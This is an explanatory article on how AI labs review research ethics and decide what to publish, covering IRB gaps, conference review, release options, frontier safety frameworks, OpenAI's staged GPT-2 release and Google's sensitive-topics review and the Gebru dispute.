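# How AI labs publicly handle ethical review and misuse risks of their research

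## What labs review, what they can withhold, and how to judge a decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that research AI and build products from it. OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic are among the largest. Much of their work is dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, software that searches for new medicines can also search for poisons. Before or during such work, a lab may carry out an ethical review to check how the work could harm people or society. Part of that review concerns misuse risk, the chance that someone deliberately uses a finding or system to cause harm. The lab then makes a publication decision about what to share, with whom and when. Law governs only a small part of this process. Labs decide most of it themselves, including how much of their reasoning to make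 public.

### Why university ethics boards leave a gap

Universities have checked research for ethical problems for decades, through boards called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and usually research ethics committees in other countries. These boards grew out of medical scandals. In the 40-year Tuskegee study, US government researchers observed 399 Black men with syphilis, deceived them about the nature of the study and never gave them the cure that became available in the 1940s. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out principles in response to such cases, which became policy in the federal regulation known as the Common Rule.

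Under the Common Rule, as set out in the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a university's officials may not approve a study that its IRB has not approved, though they may turn down one that the IRB has approved. But the rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates and that involves a "human subject", roughly a living person whom the researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information or tissue they use. Boards should also disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

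A lab might train a model on public recordings until it can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech. If the lab pays for the work itself, no volunteers take part and the recordings are not private, a board that followed the rule to the letter would find nothing to review, even though a fraudster could use the finished model to phone a bank in a customer's voice. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes risks to human subjects from risks to human society, and reports that most AI research falls outside the boards' remit for this reason.

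In practice, boards are somewhat less rigid than the rule. The federal advisory committee SACHRP found in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that many boards regularly consider people who are not subjects, such as the sexual partner of someone in a vaccine trial. But boards review only studies of human subjects, and the committee conceded that research on data that identifies nobody can harm whole groups without coming before a board. Board approval is also weak evidence that a project will do no wider harm. *Looking before we leap* (2022), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists image-recognition projects that claimed to detect homosexuality or criminality among the work that had passed institutional review.

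### What labs and conferences use instead

Several companies have set up review committees. Microsoft's research division started an ethics programme in 2013 that considers communities and societies as well as individuals. To find out how such committees work, the Ada Lovelace Institute held workshops in 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions and interviewed eight experts. According to these accounts, company committees ask broader questions than university boards and have more paid staff. One reviewed projects at several stages, including after publication. Some could halt a project, while others could only make recommendations. No company committee in the study had an outside member, and companies that did consult outsiders often had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Most of this evidence comes from what committee members were willing to say, because companies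 publish little about how they review research.

Labs can also consult outside advisers, though this has a patchy record. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes how Google closed an external advisory council one week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its members. At Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Resigning is about the strongest step advisers can take if the company is free to ignore them. A board can have binding powers, as Meta's Oversight Board does over posts on Facebook and Instagram, but that board has no say over research.

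Conferences, where AI researchers publish most of their papers, have also checked research for ethical problems. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, required authors to add a "broader impact statement" on the good and bad effects their work might have on society. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane traces the change partly to complaints about papers from the year before, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. Reviewers could also send a paper to specialist ethics reviewers. About 90% of papers carried a substantive statement, seven sentences long on average. Thirteen papers went to ethics review, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist and expanded the pool of ethics reviewers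 to 105. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds that year and accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes.

The statements probably didn't change much research. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statements, possibly when the work was nearly finished. Shevlane concludes that the scheme mainly educated researchers and did little to control dangerous technology, because a conference judges one paper at a time and can't control what others later build. The current version is advisory. According to NeurIPS (2026), flagged papers get a second round of review for ethics, but the ordinary programme committee makes every decision and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. Researchers can still post a rejected paper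 online, and a lab that never submits its work avoids the check.

Stanford University tried reviewing projects at the start, when their design can still change. According to Bernstein and colleagues, an AI institute there releases grant money only after applicants have worked through their project's risks to society with a panel of academics from fields including medicine and philosophy. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed felt that it had influenced their design. They were judging their own work, so the figure may be unreliable, but it is still better evidence of influence than a statement written in an afternoon. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could similarly tie review to the allocation of staff.

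### The range of publication choices

Discussions of risky research often make it sound as if a lab must either publish or keep quiet. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, break the choice into what a lab releases, when, and to whom. The most consequential item is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. For the imagined voice model, the main options look like this:

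| Choice | What the lab does | What it can still do if fraud follows |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Publishes the paper, code and weights | Very little, since anyone may have kept a copy |
| Paper only | Describes the method but keeps the code and weights | Keep back the rest, though skilled groups may rebuild the model |
| Staged release | Releases a weaker version, watches for misuse, then releases stronger ones | Stop before the next version |
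| Structured access | Lets people use the model through its own online service | Block users, change the rules or close the service |
| Coordinated disclosure | Warns banks and telephone companies before telling the public | Delay publication while they prepare |
| Silence | Publishes nothing | Choose any of the above later, unless the model leaks or someone else builds it |

Labs can combine these approaches. OpenAI made staged release well known with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and has offered later models through structured access. Shevlane considers flexibility the strength of structured access: the lab can approve some uses and refuse others, and can change its mind as it learns how people use the model. But outside researchers can study only what they can access through the service.

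A lab may withhold parts of its research for reasons other than caution. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that even under the field's open norms, few researchers always published everything needed to rerun their work, often for practical or commercial reasons. When a lab keeps its weights private, outsiders can't tell whether it is worried about fraud or protecting a product.

### Whom publication helps

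Whether releasing the voice model would do more harm than good depends partly on who gains from it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes comparing how much a publication helps attackers, who want to misuse a technology, with how much it helps defenders, who want to prevent that misuse.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from one another, or if they could not use it. Those who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the lab shares. A new scientific idea is most useful to strong research groups that had not quite reached it, code helps weaker groups, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. An intelligence service could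 perhaps build the voice model from scratch, whereas a small-time fraudster would get nothing even from the paper but might do a lot of damage with a program that runs on a laptop.

For defenders, the questions are whether they too would have known anyway, whether a defence exists, and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it. Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software within weeks, and automatic updates carry the fix to users, which is why security researchers commonly warn the vendor first and then publish. Fixes can be harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

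The voice model is more like the locks than the software. Criminals have already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Automatic detection might help, but it could require monitoring calls, and it would sometimes flag real people as fakes. Because much AI misuse exploits social habits like this one, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They expect the answer to vary within AI. For instance, when a lab's model finds a flaw in ordinary software, the usual argument for telling the vendor first and then the public still applies.

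The most common argument against withholding research is that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable rule for a community, but a lab acting alone may withhold its work without preventing any harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya offer the more practical answer that even a delay can help if someone uses the time to build defences. So a lab that delays a release should be able to say who is doing what in the meantime.

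The analysis covers deliberate misuse. It also intentionally leaves out accidents and the ordinary benefits of open science, which could outweigh a loss of security. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that secrecy could concentrate control of AI in a few rich labs and countries, and that labs could cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Since 2023, labs have also published frontier safety frameworks, which are standing policies that link dangerous abilities in the labs' most capable models to required safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found them at twelve companies, including all the labs named above.

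Under most of these frameworks, the lab names an ability that would be dangerous, tests its models for it, and commits to certain protections if a model has it. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then commits not to deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. As of December 2025, METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight with conditions for halting its development.

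These policies deal mainly with severe dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so the voice model probably wouldn't cross a threshold in most of them. Labs are largely free to rewrite them, although California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to METR's index of these policies, *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. Anyone checking whether a lab followed its policy therefore needs to know which version was in force at the time.

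### Five questions for every case

A good decision can come out of a poor process, and a lab can explain a bad decision very well. The same five questions therefore apply to every lab, whatever it decided:

1. Who reviewed the work, and could they stop it? A committee that can block the voice model is a stronger check than one that can only write a memo about it. It also matters whether the reviewers answer to the people who want to launch.
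2. Did the review come before the decision? An early review can change what the lab builds or releases. One that starts after the announcement can do little more than change the wording.
3. What reasons and evidence did the lab publish? "We tested it and it is safe" gives a reader nothing to work with. A lab may have to keep the details of an attack secret, but it can usually describe its tests and say whom it consulted.
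4. What did the decision cost or earn the lab? Shelving a product loses money, whereas keeping weights private while selling access can make it. The cost matters because talk is cheap, and a costly signal, one that an irresponsible lab would find expensive to imitate, is better evidence of good faith.
5. Could outsiders check it? They might test the model themselves, read an independent assessor's report or compare the lab's conduct with a promise it had made earlier. Failing that, they have only the lab's word.

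## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text, so it can continue any passage it is given. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a nine-paragraph news story featuring an invented biologist from the University of La Paz.

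OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, but published a paper on the model and the weights of a version less than a tenth of the size. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could build and release a copy, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

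### How OpenAI reached the decision

OpenAI staff had helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings. Soon afterwards the lab released a charter in which it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. According to Shevlane, who interviewed OpenAI staff and referred to them by pseudonyms, no other prominent lab was publicly arguing this at the time.

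The review of GPT-2 was informal. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that employees tried the model out, passed samples around and asked one another whether to worry about "deep fakes for text". Some urged the lab not to release it before the November 2018 US midterm elections. The samples improved during training, and around the turn of the year its fake stories about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting alarmed more of the staff.

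OpenAI's staff had other considerations besides misuse. They expected far stronger models within a few years and thought the field should start changing its habits before it had to. The senior member asked, "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related model design and listed writing realistic, long articles among its exciting potential applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release such a model in the usual way and wanted to frame the debate first.

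OpenAI reviewed GPT-2 before releasing it, but only once the model existed, and the reviewers worked for the lab. OpenAI thanked several outside scholars for comments on a draft of the announcement, but commenting did not give them a veto. Most of the research on the risks also came later. In April 2019, a member of the policy team warned colleagues that they had nowhere near enough of this research to make good decisions.

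### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it switched to staged release. A model's size is the number of parameters, or individual values, in its weights. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small version while the full one stayed private |
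| May | 355 million | It wrote less coherently than the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI had found useful applications and no attempts at misuse, and other labs were also holding back large models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model was barely more convincing than the previous one, its release would help people build detectors, and the field would have a complete example of staged release |

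OpenAI explained its decisions at every step, which few labs had done, but its account made the release seem a little more planned than it was. In November it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan" even though others had released larger models since August. The February announcement had not mentioned stages, and the senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release.

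### What OpenAI and its partners studied

In August, OpenAI announced partnerships with four research institutions that were using the delay to prepare. They could study the full model under an agreement not to share it.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed the model's writing. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

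OpenAI said the first result made it more cautious, while the second made it more inclined to release the full model because the last increase was so small. Comparing a model with the previous one is a reasonable way to judge a single step, but it can't show that the previous model was safe. A lab that relied only on such comparisons could accept a large increase in risk over several releases because each one added only a little.

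A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, meaning it trained the finished model further, on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. It found that the fine-tuned versions could generate propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use the model, but not that any had. The other two partners, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied bias in the model's writing and how well detectors worked on fine-tuned versions.

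OpenAI also did its own research on detecting machine-written text. In August it put the accuracy of automatic detectors in the low to mid 90s per cent, and estimated that a usable one would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Even a low error rate matters because most posts on a large website are genuine. A detector that misjudged 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. By November OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it considered that rate too low for the detector to be used on its own. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and fine-tuning reduced accuracy further.

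OpenAI also looked for actual misuse of GPT-2. By November it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no cases of it.

### Copies from outside OpenAI

While OpenAI waited, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, in about two months. They published it in late May. People rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team published the training code but held back the largest version, giving its weights to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked them by searching their names on Google.

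Zellers thought withholding GPT-2 was more dangerous than releasing it, because researchers could not build defences against a model they could not study. His team had turned Grover into a detector of its own fake news. In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2 so that researchers could work on detection without the weights. But Zellers's team wanted to do more than examine finished samples. OpenAI's system picked each word from a short list of the most likely ones, a pattern that detectors can easily spot and a determined attacker would change. OpenAI offered the team a restricted demonstration of one of the middle-sized models, with no way to change this setting, so the team built its own model. Shevlane thinks that by giving researchers so little access, OpenAI directly encouraged some of the copies that undermined its release.

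The next challenge came in June, when Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken him roughly 200 hours and used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. Nobody knew at the time that his model was much weaker than GPT-2.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called Leahy and described how people might misuse the model, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously after the call but still meant to publish. He then talked to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but that the precedent mattered because labs that expected ridicule for taking their time would also rush to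 release dangerous systems in the future. Leahy immediately changed his mind and kept the model private because he did not want to become known for breaking the norm of taking time before a release.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet released a model as large as the full GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put one online. On standard tests it was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the version OpenAI had just released. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but most of it went on experiments that didn't help, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the same for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users specify the style of the text, such as that of a conspiracy theory forum.

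Google's cloud business had a commercial interest in the project because it wanted researchers to write programs for its own chips rather than those of its rival Nvidia. According to Gokaslan, Google's team was happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly.

Other groups followed OpenAI's lead. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 Labs declined to release anything larger than OpenAI had, even though AI21 thought the risk was overstated. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but withheld the weights. Shevlane estimates that the whole effort delayed malicious downloaders' access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. It probably did nothing to stop governments, which could easily have paid for their own. It delayed only people with neither the money nor the skill to train a model, and by September they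 could download one from someone else.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many AI researchers reacted angrily to the February announcement. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and some complained that reporters had used the model before scientists could. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, records accusations of fear-mongering and suggestions that the lab rename itself "ClosedAI". Crootof, a law professor, had commented on OpenAI's draft. Others doubted that GPT-2 was special, and one researcher joked on Twitter that the model must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

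Opinion on OpenAI's decision was divided. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, made the case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but took no position on whether OpenAI had been wrong. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the lab, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. Looking back on the year, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that machine-learning researchers had often been critical, while those working on AI policy were largely positive.

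The suspicion was understandable, since any lab that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how good the model is. OpenAI also had reasons to want attention. It announced in March 2019 that it would stop being purely a non-profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that year. OpenAI lost no sales by withholding GPT-2, because it had nothing on sale until 2020. The main drawback was that other researchers were angry, which the senior member of OpenAI said the staff had expected. Because OpenAI gave up little by withholding the model, the decision was fairly weak evidence of good faith.

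OpenAI defended the staged release as practice for handling higher-stakes research. Clark told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle such research, and that someone had to create them where none existed. OpenAI had written in its original announcement, before the criticism, that it hoped the experiment would serve as a case study, and the interviews with Shevlane support this account. OpenAI could also have wanted attention, since an example works better if people hear about it.

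Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the intention but questioned the publicity. Some evidence suggests that the precedent held. In 2020 Microsoft withheld the weights of a language model more than ten times the size of GPT-2, a decision the senior member of OpenAI attributed to the same concerns. In 2021 OpenAI used staged release again for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In the early stages, OpenAI learned that people were using CLIP to steer image generators, which it had not considered one of the most likely uses. OpenAI's handling of the much stronger Astra models in 2026 is a harder test of the precedent.

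### Whether the caution was mistaken

OpenAI feared that people would misuse GPT-2, but it looked for misuse and found almost none. Critics have since treated that fear as a false alarm, and some compared GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic withheld that model in 2026.

OpenAI observed no misuse, but it could have missed some. Spammers have no reason to disclose which software they use, and OpenAI's own research had shown that neither readers nor detectors could reliably recognise GPT-2's text. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The public also had only the weaker versions for most of the nine months, and a model close to the full one had been available for only eleven weeks when OpenAI reported its findings. Those findings are therefore better evidence against widespread, openly discussed misuse than against a few concealed cases.

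Even so, the original fears were probably excessive for this model. The researcher who persuaded Leahy thought so at the time, and according to CSET, so did some of the policy experts who welcomed the decision. GPT-2 often repeated itself, changed the subject or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water, and people usually needed several attempts to get a good sample. OpenAI concluded that misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable.

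OpenAI's fear was exaggerated, but that doesn't by itself make the short delay a bad decision. In February, OpenAI could not know how people would use the model, and it could publish the weights later but never take them back. Crootof makes this argument but warns that anyone who relied on it alone would never publish anything, because the harms of new research are always uncertain and publication is always irreversible. OpenAI avoided this problem by collecting evidence and then releasing the model. The stronger criticism is Cohen's argument that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's results partly support him, since detectors trained on text from larger models were more accurate. In November, the lab gave better detection as a reason for releasing the weights.

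### Publication norms after GPT-2

In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and charities, held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. The guests did not agree. One of them, who had recently designed a major lab's review process, left wanting to look into adding such a check.

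The Partnership's staff then drew up questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as why they might, a year later, regret publishing a piece of work. Salesforce used these before releasing CTRL, and wrote that experts at the Partnership had reviewed the model. Shevlane found that the review was more limited than this suggested, since the Partnership's staff had not recommended release and its member organisations had taken no part. Salesforce answered the questions itself, refused to show Shevlane the answers, and had the Partnership's staff sign non-disclosure agreements.

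The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which followed two years of meetings, cited GPT-2 as an early trial and made six recommendations. It asked researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work in every paper, and conferences to set up a separate review for risk. It also asked lab leaders to review those consequences earlier and to praise people who found problems. The Partnership had found no consensus to build on, as some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their concern. It left open how to sort research by risk level and who should advise on it, and warned that its proposals could create a false sense of security.

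The angry reaction to GPT-2 may not have been typical of the field. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, conducted in September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full model. Of the 524 respondents, 59% supported review before publication for work with "some chance of adverse impact". While 84% thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. OpenAI's February release therefore broke no rule that most respondents held, since it described the methods and withheld mainly the weights and data. However, only 17% of those invited took part, and people who care about the ethics of AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey also can't show whether GPT-2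 changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked the same question before its release.

### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. The model had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could translate, answer questions and write simple software. OpenAI delayed the paper by some months, then published it in May 2020 without a blog post. A senior member of OpenAI described the result as deliberately dull. In June the lab began offering customers structured access to GPT-3.

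One policy employee told Shevlane that the service followed up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". It solved two of the earlier problems. Outside researchers could experiment with the model without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, and OpenAI could vet the companies that built products on GPT-3 and see directly how people used it, instead of looking for signs of misuse from outside.

This depended on nobody else freely releasing an equivalent model. As of February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Shevlane knew of no freely available model that matched it. The main reason was cost. Training GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing as training GPT-2, more than students could cover with spare credits from Google.

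The service was also OpenAI's first commercial product. It began in early 2020 as a tool for the lab's own researchers, and staff realised only later that they could sell it. From then on, OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to keep the weights private. Commercial access also drew attention to GPT-3, which had launched quietly. In July, early customers posted demonstrations of the model writing software, and it became one of the most talked-about AI systems up to that time.

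Leahy, by then a full-time AI researcher, thought OpenAI had been restricting the wrong thing. He told Shevlane that GPT-3 was potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done", because it had shown every other lab that making models much bigger worked. OpenAI could control who used its model, but it had already published that finding in the paper.

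## Google's review of sensitive research topics, 2020 to 2021

In June 2020, Google added a "sensitive topics" review to the checks its researchers go through before publishing. The company already screened papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Now it also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects.

The public learned of the review in December 2020, when Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described internal webpages and correspondence about it. Earlier that month, Google had parted with Timnit Gebru, a prominent ethics researcher, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Critics accused the company of using review to protect itself instead of the public.

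### What the review covered

Google's list of sensitive topics had dozens of entries. Some involved an obvious risk to people, such as face analysis and software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. Others included China, Iran, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, systems that recommend content, and any study of bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal webpage that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". The reviewers, who all worked for Google, therefore had to protect both the public and the company.

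Dave and Dastin identified three papers that authors changed at Google's request. One was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. In a draft, the authors had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and lead to political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that the systems can promote accurate information and diverse content, and they removed all references to Google products. In another paper, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes.

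The remaining paper did involve a misuse risk, since someone could use its technique to extract private information from a language model. Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors had shown how to make a model output parts of its training data, including personal details and a page of a Harry Potter novel. Yet none of the edits that reporters learned of concerned the technique. Carlini told hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", according to BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). He said the lawyers also required them to delete references to Google's technology and the finding that the model leaked copyrighted text.

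Google denied trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no issue with the subject and had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. That could explain why the lawyers objected to "breach", but it is a poor explanation for replacing "dangers" with "risks".

Google's researchers were still publishing a lot of work on ethics. Jeff Dean, the head of research, counted more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, though that total doesn't show what reviewers had removed from them.

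### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In autumn 2020 they and three colleagues wrote a survey of the risks of large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of Bender's students. Google already used a language model, BERT, in its search engine and was working on more powerful ones.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) drew on earlier studies, not new experiments, to argue that researchers should weigh the drawbacks, including environmental harm, before building ever larger models. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also pointed out that the people most exposed to climate change,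 such as those in the Maldives, rarely get models in their own languages.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, according to a 2016 survey. Filtering can make the problem worse. The builders of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which also excluded material from online spaces built by LGBTQ people. The paper recommended collecting only as much text as a team has the budget to document.

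The title comes from the paper's account of how language models work. In this account, a model learns which words tend to go together but never learns what they refer to, so its output resembles a parrot's speech ("stochastic" means governed by chance). People read meaning into the output because they are used to sentences that someone meant. This account became the paper's most disputed claim, and language models have since become far more capable than the image of a parrot suggests.

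Most of the paper's practical warnings don't depend on that claim. A model can repeat the slurs and stereotypes in its training data, and extremists could use one to fill a recruitment forum with posts from imaginary supporters. People may also trust a fluent translation that is wrong. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after software translated "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them" in Hebrew.

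### How Google handled the paper

According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Gebru told Dean about the paper in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. The paper passed internal review, and the authors submitted it to a conference.

In November, Google executive Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her until the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a list of objections with instructions to read it aloud to Gebru without giving her a copy. Gebru's notes record complaints that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak, and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. The list included no specific edits. Gebru replied with six pages and asked how the authors could revise the paper.

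Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails in which Gebru and Dean each described the dispute to colleagues. Together with their later statements, the emails give two conflicting accounts:

| Point in dispute | Gebru | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She told the public relations and policy teams before writing the paper, and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment | The authors shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks |
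| Review | Unnamed people objected, and nobody would discuss changes | A team from several departments reviewed the paper as usual and gave the authors feedback |
| Quality | Many leading institutions had cited the research she relied on | The paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased |
| Departure | Google fired her | She resigned |

Dean's own email confirms that someone at Google approved the paper before the authors submitted it. The authors may have broken the two-week rule, but the review that blocked the paper came after that approval.

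Dean's criticism of the paper's quality was fair for at least one number. In February 2021 he complained to staff about a figure that was "off by close to a factor of a hundred", probably the 284 tonnes. That April, he and other Google researchers calculated that the design search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes. But Google had not published that calculation when it ordered the retraction, and authors can normally fix a bad number by revising the paper. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Even Dean conceded, in a statement reported by O'Brien, that it made valid points, though he said its gaps had left Google uncomfortable about putting its name on the paper.

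It is still unclear who decided to block the paper, or why. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether it went through the sensitive-topics review. One employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, Google's main businesses. Others suspected a turf war with rival ethics teams. Google said its managers had explained so little partly because they feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company.

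### Two departures and a promise of reform

On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after preparing her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of silencing marginalised people and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, they changed nothing.

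Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed, saying that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google calls this a resignation, but "fired" seems more accurate because Gebru had only offered to leave later and on a condition.

Gebru, who is Black, said Google had treated her work differently because of her identity. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting her. Her team wrote to Google's chief executive that its research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests", as Fortune (2020) reported.

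Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. In a statement published in Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021), Google said that her account had copied thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts. Google fired her in February for breaking its conduct and security rules. Mitchell said that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing, which is compatible with Google's description of what she did.

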